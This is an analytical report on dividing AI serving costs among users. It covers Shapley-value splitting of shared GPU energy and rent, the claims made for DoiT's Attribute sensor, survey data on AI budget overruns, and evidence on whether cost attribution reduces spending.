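The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to such records, whether they come from a sensor, a gateway or the provider. The company must have a legal basis for collecting them and tell employees what it collects and why, and it should keep no more than it needs. Consent is usually a weak basis because employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. Systematic monitoring may also require a written assessment of the risks to staff.

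National and state rules can add to this. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say in introducing technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. New York State requires private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to notify new employees in writing.

A company can meet many of these obligations more easily by collecting less data. For budgeting it usually needs only each team's total, so it could group users by team and show individual names only to the few people who investigate unusual spending. Full session records are much more intrusive because they can show what an engineer asked for and what the agent did, and the finance team rarely needs them to explain a bill.

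The company should be especially careful about using the figures to judge performance. Jane's $400 might reflect a difficult project, a faulty agent or a wasteful way of working, and the company can't tell which from the amount alone. If it told employees that it was collecting the data to control costs, using the data to rank them would be a new purpose that needed its own justification.

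## How to divide the cost of a shared GPU

Suppose the software company stops buying tokens and runs its own model on a rented GPU. Even if Attribute's sensor accurately recorded the tokens and duration of every request from North and South, the company would still have to decide how to divide the rent, because a GPU does much of its work for several requests at once.

### How a GPU serves a batch

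Companies usually run models with a serving engine, a program that takes in requests and schedules them on the GPU. Researchers who study the cost of shared GPUs mostly use vLLM, an open-source engine. The engine groups requests into a batch and processes them together in steps, each of which is one pass through the model.

Every request has two phases. In prefill, the engine reads the prompt. It can process thousands of prompt tokens in a single step, and it stores the intermediate results in the KV cache, a reserved part of the GPU's memory. In decode, the engine writes the answer one token per step, using the KV cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens might take one or two steps to read and about a thousand to answer.

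The GPU also has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, once per step, whether the step serves one request or a hundred. In *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on an Nvidia H100 running a 7-billion-parameter model. A decode step used 2.66 joules with one request and 9.15 joules with 256, so the energy per request fell by almost 99%.

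This makes reading the weights a joint cost, one that several users cause together and that remains if one leaves. If North sent nothing, the GPU would still read the weights at every step of South's requests.

The KV cache creates joint costs too. Requests that begin with the same instructions can share one stored copy. The engine also sets memory aside for busy periods, and much of it may sit unused the rest of the time. The company also pays rent for the hours when no requests arrive.

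### Two requests that cost less together

Suppose South sends request A and North sends request B, and both requests have the same number of tokens. The company tests them on its GPU and finds that A alone costs 6, B alone costs 4, and the two together cost 7.

Dropping B would cut the cost from 7 to 6, saving 1. Dropping A would cut it from 7 to 4, saving 3. These savings add up to 4. The remaining 3 is the joint cost, which the company pays as long as it serves either request. More precise measurement wouldn't help divide it, because all three totals are already exact.

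The company therefore needs a rule, and several are reasonable:

| Rule | A pays | B pays | Idea of fairness behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by tokens | 3.5 | 3.5 | The same amount of text costs the same |
| Split in proportion to the cost alone | 4.2 | 2.8 | Everyone gets the same percentage discount |
| Shapley value | 4.5 | 2.5 | Everyone pays the average of what they add |
| Charge B only what it adds to A | 6 | 1 | A newcomer pays only the extra cost |

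The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, averages what each request adds over every order in which the requests could have arrived. If A comes first, it adds 6 and B then adds 1. If B comes first, it adds 4 and A then adds 3. A's average is (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5 and B's is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5.

With two requests, this means charging each one the cost that it alone causes, plus half the joint cost. A's charge is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, and B's is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Each charge is 1.5 less than the cost of running that request alone. A split by tokens would save 2.5 on A and only 0.5 on B.

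The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The charges add up to the total cost. Requests that have the same effect on cost are charged the same amount. A request that never adds any cost is charged nothing. If the company divides two bills separately, each request's two charges add up to what it would be charged if the company divided the combined bill.

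The rule has practical drawbacks, though. The company has to know what combinations of customers that never occurred would have cost. A customer's charge also depends on who else was using the GPU, so North can't predict its bill from its own tokens alone. A company could sensibly charge customers by the token, which makes bills easier to predict, and use the Shapley value internally to find out which customers it loses money on.

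### Replaying every combination of eight requests

Two requests have three combinations to test, and eight have 255. *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much the same research group, describes a system called JouleShare that ran all 255 separately on a GPU and recorded the power draw ten times a second. JouleShare then used these measurements to calculate the exact Shapley value of each request.

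They tested 80 groups of requests, using four models and covering chat, long documents, step-by-step reasoning and artificial mixes of short and long texts. They ran each group both with all the requests starting together (static batching) and with requests joining as they arrived (continuous batching), for 40,800 runs in total. With static batching, serving eight requests together used 1,989 joules on average, compared with 8,532 for serving them one at a time.

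When energy was split by tokens, roughly a quarter of it went to the wrong requests, taking the Shapley value as correct. Luo and colleagues added up the absolute differences between each request's token-based share and its Shapley value. The sum averaged 44% of a batch's energy with static batching and 46% with continuous batching. It counts each misplaced joule twice, because a joule added to one request's share is missing from another's, so the misplaced energy is about half the sum. The percentages of misplaced energy in the rest of this section are halved in the same way.

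The error was larger when the requests differed more. With static batching, it was 5% to 8% for chat, where most requests were similar, and 24% to 46% for the artificial mixes. In the worst group, a request with an 8,254-token prompt was charged 2,528 joules, although its Shapley value was 975. The engine reads a long prompt in bulk, which takes less energy per token than writing an answer over hundreds of steps.

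This problem didn't arise in the earlier example because every request had the same token counts. Real summaries would probably have long prompts and short answers, while the support agent might write longer ones. A split by total tokens would then charge too much for summaries, which make up most of North's use, and too little for South's support conversations, so the company would underestimate its loss on South.

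Charging more for output tokens, as providers do, doesn't solve much of the problem. Luo and colleagues fitted separate energy rates for input and output, which reduced the misplaced energy only from 22% to 18% with static batching. In their later paper, they counted each output token five times and still found large errors. In one batch of eight, a request with 4,157 input tokens and 124 output tokens was assigned 356 joules, compared with its Shapley value of 127.

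JCalib, a statistical model that the group trained on the JouleShare measurements, did better. It predicts each request's Shapley value from the token counts of that request and the others in its batch. It misplaced 6% of the energy with static batching and 9% with continuous batching. A company could use it without replaying its own traffic, although someone has to run the replays that provide its training data.

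### Larger batches

Real engines can serve hundreds of requests at once, and the number of combinations doubles with each one added. A batch of 32 would need about 4.3 billion runs. The later paper introduces StepSplit, which avoids the runs by using the structure of a step. Each step has a joint part, mostly for reading the weights, and a part that each request adds by itself. This gives a simple formula for the Shapley value:

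charge for a request = energy the request adds itself + an equal share of the joint energy of every step it takes part in

Suppose reading the weights costs 1 unit per step. North's request takes two steps and South's takes six, and they start together. They split the cost of the first two steps equally, so each pays 1 unit. South then pays 4 units for the steps it takes alone. Of the 6 units of joint cost, North pays 1 and South pays 5, and each also pays for the energy its own request adds.

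Luo and colleagues checked StepSplit against 529,513 GPU runs, covering seven models and three generations of Nvidia chips. They measured exact Shapley values for groups of eight and estimated them from samples for larger groups. For batches of 8 to 256 requests that started together, StepSplit misallocated at most about 2% of the energy, while token splitting misallocated 7% to 31%. For 8 to 128 requests under continuous batching, StepSplit misallocated at most about 3% and token splitting 10% to 36%.

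Continuous batching needs an extra calculation because removing one request changes when the others run. If South's long prompt delays the batch, more of North's requests may arrive in the meantime and share later steps. StepSplit simulates the engine's schedule with different requests missing, which takes up to about an hour on one ordinary CPU core. A live version skips the simulation and adds 47 microseconds to each step, but it misallocated 4% to 6% of the energy in two tests.

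Requests can share the cost of cached text, as they do the cost of the weights. If requests from North and South begin with the same instructions, the engine may process the text when North's request arrives and reuse the result for South's. Charging North the full cost would penalise it for arriving first. StepSplit divides the cost equally among the requests that contain the text. In tests with groups of eight, this assigned less than 1% of the energy to the wrong requests, compared with 1% to 7% when the first request was charged for all of it.

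These results are good evidence that a company can calculate Shapley values for a busy GPU, but they don't show that it should bill customers that way. When Luo and colleagues enlarged a batch from 32 requests to 256, the Shapley values of the original 32 fell to between 29% and 86% of their earlier values. South's cost could therefore drop sharply because North sent more requests. The researchers suggest that a provider quote a price in advance and use the Shapley value to settle the bill afterwards, or just to report the energy used.

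The company also has to decide who counts as a user. Suppose a step serves three requests from South and one from North, and its joint cost is 8. South pays 6 and North pays 2 if each request counts separately, but they pay 4 each if each customer counts once. Both splits are Shapley values. StepSplit counts requests because the engine schedules them. That is a sensible choice, but the four conditions don't require it.

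Another approach divides time instead of energy. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMVisor*, wanted to let several customers each reserve a share of one engine's GPU time. Their formula estimates how long a step takes:

time = β + a₁ × (tokens processed) + a₂ × (stored tokens read from the KV cache) + a₃ × (sum of the squares of each request's tokens) + a₄ × (a term for the size of the batch)

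The constants come from a short trial on each GPU. β is the fixed time every batch needs, for example to read the weights. The squared term reflects the extra work of comparing the tokens in a long prompt with one another. The calculation takes microseconds, so the engine can run it while deciding what to schedule next.

Jin and colleagues compared LLMVisor with a formula based only on token counts, using three models on A100 and H100 chips. For decode, 90% of LLMVisor's estimates were within about 6% of the true time on average, compared with 21% for the formula. For prefill, the figures were 2% and 5%, excluding two outliers.

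These figures measure how well LLMVisor predicts the time of a whole step, not how fairly it divides that time among requests. The terms for tokens and stored text separate naturally by request, but β does not, and the paper doesn't specify how to split it. Even if LLMVisor estimates the joint cost accurately, the company still has to choose a rule for dividing it.

### Tokens, time and memory

Urista (2026), in *Who Pays for the KV Cache?*, compared several ways of measuring use without treating any of them as correct. In one experiment, four simulated customers shared an H100 running vLLM. One of them, "search", sent long prompts and received short answers. It owed 16.5% to 18.9% of the bill when use was measured by tokens, but 4.7% to 5.3% when use was measured by time, with every 50 milliseconds split equally among the requests in progress.

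On the paper's illustrative GPU bill of $17,280 a month, that difference is between $2,000 and $2,400. The experiment had only one two-minute run at each level of traffic, so the exact difference is uncertain, but the token charge was higher every time. Splitting by time has its own flaw, because a request waiting while another's prompt is processed is charged as much as one using the GPU.

The same experiment shows why the standard measure of GPU use is a poor guide to cost. Nvidia's tool counts the GPU as busy whenever it is running anything, so it reported 97% use at the lowest level of traffic and 99% at the highest, even though the GPU completed seven times as many requests at the highest. Judged by memory, the GPU looked mostly unused, because requests filled only 0.7% to 8.1% of the KV cache. Power draw rose with traffic, from 469 to 660 watts, but much less steeply than the number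 of requests.

Urista also built unalloc, a tool that combines a company's GPU bill with its gateway log and its bills from OpenAI and Anthropic. It gets the GPU costs from OpenCost, an open-source program that estimates the cost of work on Kubernetes clusters. Combining these records can count the same spending twice. In a made-up month with $41,420 of spending in the cluster and through the gateway, turning on every source raised the total to $57,813. Of the additional $16,393, $11,815 was spending the tool had already counted from the gateway log, and the rest was spending that had bypassed the gateway.

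Another test used an invented GPU bill of $38,400 for models that run across several machines. Only the lead machine in each group had the team's label, so 66% of the cost had no owner. When unalloc fell back on a different label, the unowned share dropped to 4%, but the tool assigned 61% of the bill to "vllm", the name of the software. A company that checked only the percentage allocated would have missed this error.

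### Who pays when the GPU is idle

The energy studies leave out some of what the company pays for. JouleShare subtracts the power that an idle GPU would draw anyway. StepSplit includes that power while the GPU is serving requests, when it accounts for 24% to 46% of the energy, but leaves out the periods with no requests. Both choices make sense for a study of energy, but the company also pays rent for the idle hours.

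Applying the Shapley value directly to the rent can charge teams equally even when their use is very different. Suppose one GPU, at $96 a day, is enough for North, South or both together. The first team counted adds $96 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each team pays $48, even if South sends nine times as many requests as North. Most companies would want the charge to reflect use, but then they need another rule for the part of the rent that can't be traced to use.

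That part can be most of the bill. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) ran the model Mixtral 8x7B on two H100s that together cost $13.96 an hour. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. The cost fell by a factor of 17.5 because the same hourly rent was spread over more tokens.

At the lower rate, the company would generate about 920,000 output tokens an hour. These would cost $0.80 at the busy price, and the other $13.16 of the hourly rent would pay for unused capacity. Other models in the study had even wider ranges, up to 36-fold. The effect is too large to ignore, although Patil used artificial requests of a fixed length, so a company with different traffic would get different prices.

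Nadler and Meijer's *OpenCost 1.121.0* reports two costs for a model on a shared GPU. The usage-based cost covers only the resources the model consumes while it is working. The allocation-based cost also includes idle time and shared equipment, so it matches the bill. In their example, a million tokens cost $1 by use and $4 by allocation, so the company uses 25% of what it pays for. If a provider charges $2 for the same tokens, the company pays twice as much to run the model itself, even though the usage-based cost is lower than the provider's price.

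A company comparing its own GPUs with a provider's prices should use the second figure. Nadler and Meijer also describe the usage-based cost per token as stable however busy the model is, which is hard to reconcile with the research on batching. In one StepSplit test, the joint energy per request fell from 70.6 joules in a batch of 16 to 5.4 joules in a batch of 256. OpenCost's developers tested the feature on a cluster with 109 GPUs and 30 models, but were still working on assigning the costs to teams and workloads.

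Suppose the software company's GPU costs $96 a day and, by some agreed measure, South uses $18 of it and North uses $6. The remaining $72 is idle time, and the company could divide it in several ways:

| Rule for the $72 | North's cost | South's cost | Company's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | $24 | $72 | $0 |
| Equally | $42 | $54 | $0 |
| Charge North, whose contract requires the GPU to stay on | $78 | $18 | $0 |
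| Treat it as the company's overhead | $6 | $18 | $72 |

Each customer still pays the company $1,500 a month, or about $50 a day. South is unprofitable under the first two rules and profitable under the others. North loses money only if the company assigns it the cost of keeping the GPU on. The measured use is identical in all four cases, and a sensor doesn't record the contract's terms.

The choice also changes how complete a cost report looks. In one of Urista's simulations, splitting a GPU's cost by memory left 84.5% of it unallocated when idle capacity was listed as a separate item with no owner. Dividing the idle capacity among the customers reduced this to 9.1%, but added no information about who had used what. If DoiT's "100% AI allocated" included GPUs, a buyer could therefore learn little about accuracy from it unless DoiT also explained how it treats idle capacity.

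### What Attribute can measure on a GPU

*AI Cost Attribution* (Palmer, 2026) makes DoiT's boldest claims about GPUs. It says the sensor observes "every GPU cycle" and leaves "nothing to infer", and it predicts an end to billing disputes between teams that share GPUs.

DoiT gives few details of how this works. Palmer's guide to eBPF sensors lists GPU scheduling among the kernel events a sensor might attach to. The guide also says that a sensor can see inside a shared GPU, but the explanation is about network traffic, which the sensor traces back to the program that sent it. Likewise, Attribute's *AI & Cloud Cost Observability without tagging* describes its use of eBPF as "runtime network traffic analysis". Network traffic can show that South sent a request to the GPU, but not how much of the GPU's work the request caused.

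DoiT's service description promises data on GPU use by process and container, as well as on traffic. This would be enough when one program has the GPU to itself. If a team trains a model on it for six hours, the sensor can assign six GPU-hours to that job, as Solovey says it does. The data would be less helpful when vLLM serves North and South, because both customers' requests run inside the same vLLM process. The sensor would correctly attribute the whole GPU to vLLM, but that figure wouldn't show how much each customer used.

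Ingero, which makes an open-source eBPF tool for GPUs, is more open about the limits of this method. Its tool records each container's calls to CUDA, the Nvidia software that programs use to run work on the GPU. If two programs compete inside the chip, the tool can show that both slowed down but not why, because that information comes from the chip's own counters.

The serving engine holds most of what a company would need for a finer division:

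| Information | Could a sensor outside the engine get it? |
|---|---|
| Which program used the GPU, and when | Yes, from calls to the GPU software |
| Who sent each request, and its token counts | Usually, if it can read the traffic and the engine reports the counts |
| Which requests shared each step | No, this is in the engine's scheduler |
| Which requests held or reused parts of the KV cache | Only partly, if the engine reports cached tokens |

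StepSplit gets the missing information by adding code around three functions in vLLM's scheduler. This doesn't change vLLM itself, but it is a form of instrumentation, which DoiT says customers don't need. DoiT could supply a similar component for vLLM, as it already does for Java programs, but its documents don't mention one.

Attribute could still make a reasonable estimate from outside. JCalib needs only token counts and a list of the requests that were active at the same time, and a sensor could collect both. But the estimate would be less accurate on a busy GPU. In Luo and colleagues' tests under continuous batching with up to 128 requests, JCalib misallocated up to 28% of the energy. A company could also do the same calculation from its gateway's records, without a sensor.

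Whichever data it uses, DoiT needs a rule for dividing the cost. Solovey writes that Attribute splits shared resources by observed consumption "rather than arbitrary allocation keys", and Attribute says it assigns costs by measurement and "not estimate". But tokens, time, memory and energy are all measures of consumption, and they can produce very different bills. DoiT doesn't document which one it uses for a shared GPU, or who pays for idle time. Its engineers may well settle this with each customer when they set up the product.

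Some other vendors publish at least part of their rules. CloudZero divides the cost of a shared machine, including idle time, according to how much processor, memory and GPU capacity each program requested. Grafana's *manage costs* bases each program's cost on the processor and memory capacity it requested or what it used, whichever is greater. AWS's *EKS cluster wide GPU Cost Attribution*, a worked example for dividing GPU costs on Kubernetes, calculates one cost from the share of the GPU requested and another from the share used, and calls the difference waste. None of these methods would separate North's share of the cost from South's within one vLLM process, but a customer can check and dispute the arithmetic.

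Umbrella Cost's *K8s Usage and Waste Algoritem* says there is no "correct" way to split the cost of a shared machine among the programs on it, because only the total cost is objective. Umbrella Cost lets customers set the weights for processor, memory and network. The FinOps Foundation likewise expects each company to have a strategy for allocating shared costs to budgets.

Palmer's prediction about billing disputes therefore seems too optimistic. Better measurement would settle disputes about who sent which requests, and those may be the most common kind. But a team with long prompts and a team with long answers could accept every figure in Attribute's report and still disagree about whether to split the bill by tokens or by time.

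A buyer can run a short test on one GPU to find out which rule Attribute applies. The buyer would send long prompts with short answers under North's name and short prompts with long answers under South's, with the same total number of tokens for each, and then leave the GPU idle for an hour. If Attribute reported equal costs for the two, it would probably be splitting by tokens. The charge for the idle hour would show who pays for unused time.

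## Whether knowing who spent the money controls spending

Even if the software company knows it loses $138 a month on South, it will keep losing that money until someone raises the fee, moves the support agent to a cheaper model or reduces the number of steps the agent takes. DoiT expects people to act once they have prompt, detailed figures. Others in the field think companies more often fail to act because they haven't agreed on what counts as a return on AI, or on who may cut the spending.

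Kinha (2026), in *Tokens Are Easy to Count. Context Is Harder*, makes DoiT's case with a company whose AI spending rose 40% in a month. He gives four possible causes, each calling for a different response: invest more, change the model, limit the agent or renegotiate a price. The total can't tell the company which one it needs. Attribution helps with all four, but to different degrees:

| Cause of the rise | What attribution can show | What the company still has to find out |
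|---|---|---|
| A feature is winning customers | The feature's cost | Whether customers stay or pay more because of it |
| An internal task uses an expensive model | The task and the model | Whether a cheaper model would do the work well enough |
| An agent makes needless calls | The agent and its calls | Which calls were needless |
| One customer uses far more than the rest | The customer's cost | What the customer pays |

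Knowing who spent the money comes closest to settling the last case, South's, because the company can look up the fee. In the other three, the company learns where to look, but someone who understands the work has to judge the spending.

### DoiT's survey of 500 finance leaders

*The AI Spending Data Your Board Is About to Ask You About* (Hubley, 2026) reports the results of a survey on AI spending that DoiT commissioned from the agency Sapio Research. Sapio questioned 500 finance leaders online in February 2026. All were managers or above at US or UK organisations that had at least 1,000 employees and were already spending money on AI.

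In the previous 12 months, 79% had gone over budget on AI. Only 15% could calculate their return on AI "without significant bottlenecks", though others may have been able to do so with difficulty. Meanwhile, 83% expected clear, measurable returns within a year.

When asked what stood in the way of measuring returns, 40% of respondents named the pace of technological change, 37% said that finance and engineering define success differently, and 36% named a lack of clear attribution, the only one of the three that Attribute addresses. The three answers are nearly tied, since the margin of error for the whole sample is 4.4 percentage points.

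The oddest result concerns how well the respondents thought their organisations practised FinOps:

| Self-rated FinOps practice | Went over budget on AI | Mean overspend |
|---|---|---|
| Very mature or leading edge | 89% | 30.9% |
| Early stages | 69% | 16.1% |

Hubley doesn't give the size of each group. If each had 100 people, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 11 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

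### Why mature companies might report more overruns

Hubley's explanation is that mature organisations run larger and more complex AI programmes, and detect overruns that others miss.

The second half is plausible, but it depends less on attribution than it seems to. A company can detect an overrun by comparing its total bill with its budget, without knowing who spent the money. It would miss an overrun if it had never set an AI budget, or if its AI charges were scattered among cloud bills and staff expenses. The survey offers some support for this, since US organisations were more likely than British ones to have formal budgets (80% to 67%) and also overran more often. But the same pattern would appear if US companies were less careful.

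The survey's results by company size don't support the first half of the explanation, that bigger budgets lead to more overruns. Organisations with fewer than 5,000 employees had smaller AI budgets than larger ones, but 81% of them exceeded their budgets, compared with 76% of the larger organisations, and their mean overspend was higher. The five-point gap could be due to chance.

Cause and effect could also be reversed. A company that has just overspent badly may hire FinOps staff, buy better tools, and then describe itself as mature.

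The ratings are also questionable. Among top executives, 93% called their organisation's FinOps mature or better, compared with 60% of managers. Hubley writes that both groups are "describing the same organization", but Sapio recruited individuals from a panel, so most probably work for different companies. If executives are also more likely to hear about overruns, part of the link between maturity and overspending may reflect respondents' seniority. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers would need to follow the same companies as their practices improved and compare budgets with invoices each time.

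DoiT has used the result in two ways. Hubley takes it to mean that good tools reveal overruns but don't prevent them, and warns technology executives not to promise their boards prevention. A month later, Kinha cited it to CRN when explaining why DoiT needed a new technology for AI costs. Mature companies may report more overruns because their existing tools work and detect more of them, or because those tools can't cope with AI, in which case Hubley's reassurance is misplaced. Both explanations could be partly true, but neither would show that better attribution lowers spending.

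Hubley's main advice is for finance and engineering to agree on what success means before choosing tools. Companies that buy the tools first, Hubley writes, "produce numbers no one believes". DoiT published this on 9 June, four weeks before it launched a measurement product. It is good advice for buyers of Attribute.

### What other surveys found

Other surveys from 2026 also found that companies struggle to measure returns, but estimates of how often they overspend vary. In SpendHound's *The AI Spend Report* (2026), 46% of 172 finance and procurement leaders said they had exceeded their AI budget in 2025, far below DoiT's 79%. The two surveys covered different periods and types of respondents, which may explain some of the difference. Overruns are evidently common, but DoiT's figure looks high.

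The figures on returns are closer to the question. CloudZero's *Finding the ROI of AI* (2026) surveyed 260 finance executives about linking AI spending to business outcomes. Of these, 87% said they needed to do so within a year, and 22% said they already could. CloudZero and SpendHound are independent of DoiT, but like DoiT they sell help with spending and benefit from worries about it.

The FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,192 people, mostly practitioners. The new tool feature they wanted most was detailed monitoring of AI spending by token, request and GPU use, which is good news for DoiT. Their main difficulties with AI costs were visibility, allocation and proving value. Attribute could help with the first two. On whether AI was providing value, one practitioner said, "No one can answer that question yet."

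The research firm Forrester had a similar impression of the foundation's June conference. Its *Dollars And Sense At FinOps X 2026* (2026) describes AI value as the most urgent unresolved topic there and reports that companies were increasing their AI spending faster than their ability to measure its results.

### Who owns the budget

A company needs someone with the authority to stop paying for AI, even if it agrees on what it wants from AI. In DoiT's survey, 55% said technology leaders were accountable for AI spending and 53% said finance leaders were, so some respondents must have named both. Executives were three times as likely as managers to say that the chief executive had the final word in a dispute. Hubley concludes that when several people share responsibility for spending, usually none of them takes it.

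*Why the AI Boom Is Running Into a Cost Reckoning* (Dhar, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Dhar, a senior vice president at IBM Consulting, argues that no single department can own token spending because it involves finance, system design, staffing and strategy. Dhar would tie each use of AI to a specific process and a measurable outcome, review it every three to six months, and reject any use that can't return 2.5 to 3 times its cost. IBM sells consulting and software for choosing among models, so this advice suits its business, just as DoiT's advice suits its own.

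The two positions can be reconciled, because several departments can agree on the goal while one named person holds the power to cut the spending. Without that person, the software company could take months to decide what to do about South. Sales sets South's fee, engineers choose the model, and a product manager decides how thorough the support agent should be, so each could read the same accurate report and wait for one of the others to act.

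In the FinOps Foundation's survey, 78% of FinOps teams, which track spending, reported to the chief technology or information officer and 8% to the chief financial officer. So they are close to the engineers who can explain the spending, but they also work for the department that does much of it.

### Seeing, warning and stopping

Kinha's promise of figures "before the next bill arrives" matters most when an agent runs out of control. Suppose one starts a thousand sub-agents at midnight, and together they spend $10 a minute. Attribute notices at 12:05. What the fault costs then depends on what happens next:

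| Response | Time the agents stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic limit blocks them | 12:05 a.m. | $50 |
| An alert wakes an engineer | 12:30 a.m. | $300 |
| Someone reads the alert at work | 9:00 a.m. | $5,400 |

DoiT advertises real-time alerts for unexpected jumps in token use, and on its product page it also offers to "Pause keys or swap models when usage crosses policy". But in its service description, DoiT writes that "Attribute reports cost; it does not change running infrastructure."

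The two statements may not contradict each other. The second comes from a list of things DoiT's engineers won't do for a customer, and pausing an API key doesn't necessarily change any infrastructure. But the product page also promises "read-only access", and Klartag (2026), in *The Complete Guide to Cloud and AI Cost Attribution*, writes that the sensor doesn't intercept or modify traffic. The sensor therefore can't block a request itself. To pause a key, some other program would need permission to change settings at the provider or the gateway, and DoiT documents neither the program nor the permission. Perhaps Attribute sends a signal and the customer's own systems pause the key.

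A customer should also ask which alerts come with Attribute alone, because the service description mentions feeding Attribute's data into budgets and anomaly detection in DoiT's older Cloud Intelligence platform "where present". A simple test would be to give a harmless agent a limit of a few dollars, let it exceed the limit, and time how long it takes for an alert to arrive and for the calls to stop.

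Pausing a key could also do more damage than the agent does. The software company's gateway uses one provider key for everything, so pausing that key would cut off both features for both customers. The gateway could block only the support agent's requests for South, provided it can identify the caller, so it is a better place for a hard limit, whichever tool traces the costs.

Attribution can help the company set that limit. South's support agent normally costs about $47 a day, so a cap of $100 would allow for a busy day and still limit the cost of a fault. The company would have to review the cap as South grew, or the cap might cut off the kind of successful feature that Kinha says deserves more money.

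Companies can prevent some overspending without tracing it to individual users. Dhar cites an Axios report about an organisation that spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit employees' AI use. A cap on total spending would have stopped that.

An alert can also fail even when someone has planned how to respond to it. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined posts by users of OpenClaw, an AI agent. The users complained that costs built up unseen and that their bills didn't show which of the agent's actions had cost money. Attribution would help with that. But one user had set an alert at 40,000 input tokens and added steps to shrink the conversation to under 20,000, and still couldn't keep messages below 100,000.

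### Whether attribution has changed what anyone spends

DoiT's best-known customer story for Attribute is about Island, which makes a web browser for businesses. Island serves hundreds of companies from shared servers and databases on AWS, and couldn't work out how much each company cost to serve. According to DoiT's *Island gains true cost-per-customer visibility, without tagging*, Attribute provided costs per customer and per feature within days, which led to better decisions about prices and margins.

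DoiT doesn't describe any of those decisions or give Island's spending before and after. The story also doesn't mention AI tokens, although DoiT uses it on Attribute's AI page, where it calls Island "the enterprise AI platform". The text largely repeats *Island*, which Attribute published before DoiT bought the company. The case is reasonable evidence that a demanding customer found the cost figures useful, but not that the figures reduced spending.

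Another customer, Accrete AI, did report a saving. Attribute showed that one of Accrete's services was sending large amounts of data by an inefficient network route. Accrete's engineers changed the route, and the service's monthly cost fell from $63,000 to $17,000, according to DoiT's *From flying blind on cloud costs to product margin visibility*. Attribution ought to work this way, with the tool finding a cost and people who can fix it doing so. But DoiT chose the example, and the saving was on network traffic, not tokens.

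For *The Untapped Potential of IT Chargeback* (1997), Ross, Vitale and Beath interviewed managers at ten large US companies that charged departments for their computing, a practice called chargeback. The companies used three approaches, and all of them led managers to try to cut costs. An accountant at one company said that once a service had a price, people began asking, "How much do we really need this?" DoiT will set up reports for either chargeback or showback, which means showing a department its costs without taking the money from its budget.

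The charges often caused resentment too. Managers felt that they were economising while the computing department passed on costs it wasn't controlling. The approach that worked best involved regular discussion between the two sides about priorities and the value of the services. Ross and colleagues relied on interviews and had no comparison group, so they can't show how much money chargeback saved. The companies they studied were also buying mainframe time and printing, although anyone sharing a GPU would recognise the managers' complaint.

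Ross and colleagues also point out that charging by use may not change behaviour if rates rise whenever use falls. This could easily happen with the $96-a-day GPU if the company splits the whole rent in proportion to use, charging South $72 and North $24. If South halves its use, its charge falls by $14.40 to $57.60, and North's rises by the same amount to $38.40. The company still spends $96 unless it can then rent less capacity.

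Showing people a cost before they incur it may work better. *Tokalator* (2026) describes a tool that shows developers how many tokens their next request to a coding assistant will use. In one example, removing files that happened to be open in the editor cut the text sent by 21.2%. Of the users surveyed, 82% named the preview as the feature they valued most. These results support Kinha's view that engineers should have cost information "before the money is spent", though they don't measure how much people save in daily work. Attribute's sensor records a request when a program makes it, so its figures can influence only later requests.

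### What the spending produced

Uber shows how a company can know who uses AI and still not know what it gets in return. It encouraged employees to use AI tools as much as possible, especially Anthropic's Claude Code, and ranked engineers by their use on leaderboards. In *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, Rogelberg (2026) reported for Fortune that Uber spent that budget in the first few months of the year. By late May, 95% of Uber's engineers used AI tools every month and 70% of the code they committed came from AI, according to the Miami Herald. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the link to useful new features for consumers "is not there yet."

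The leaderboards were a form of attribution. Uber knew which engineers used the most AI, and it used that knowledge to encourage more spending. A report of who spent what can push costs up or down, depending on what the company rewards.

In August, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that the cost per token had fallen even though four times as many employees were using the most advanced tools. Uber had improved its caching, changed the default model, tested models for efficiency and let engineers see what they were spending per hour. Showing engineers their spending supports DoiT's case, although nobody can tell how much it contributed. Naga didn't say whether Uber's total use had gone up or down, and a company's bill can rise even when tokens get cheaper. Rogelberg cites a Bain & Company brief which found that token costs halved over a year while companies' use grew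 by 450%, which together would multiply spending by 2.75.

JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, records the tokens each engineer's coding agents use through its gateway, so it can already attribute usage to individuals. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova et al., 2026) compares five weeks of these records with the commits (recorded sets of code changes) of 404 engineers. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, commits rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users.

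Much of that difference may be useful work. In almost nine out of ten evaluations in a separate company survey, technical staff reported using agents for tasks such as research and planning, which may never produce a commit. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't tell such work from waste in the token records, so they recommend using token spending for resource accounting at most, and judging the work by its results. Attribute could improve the accounting, but a more exact count of an engineer's tokens still wouldn't show whether the work was useful.

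The results also depend on which stage of the work a company measures. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the supply of new apps grew overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

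Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code and manage its release. Their data exclude most software that companies build for internal use and measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Better agents could also take over more of the review.

Suppose a team used to make 100 commits and 10 releases a month. With AI, at the study's average rates, it makes 280 commits and 13 releases, and its AI bill is $2,800. That is $10 per commit, $215 per release or $933 for each additional release. Even if the $2,800 were attributed exactly right, the finance team might quote $933 per additional release while the engineers quoted $10 per commit.

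South is an easier case because it pays a fee that the software company can compare with the cost. But the $138 loss is calculated from only one month's fee and AI bill. If the support agent is the reason South renews its contract, the company might be right to keep paying for the agent.
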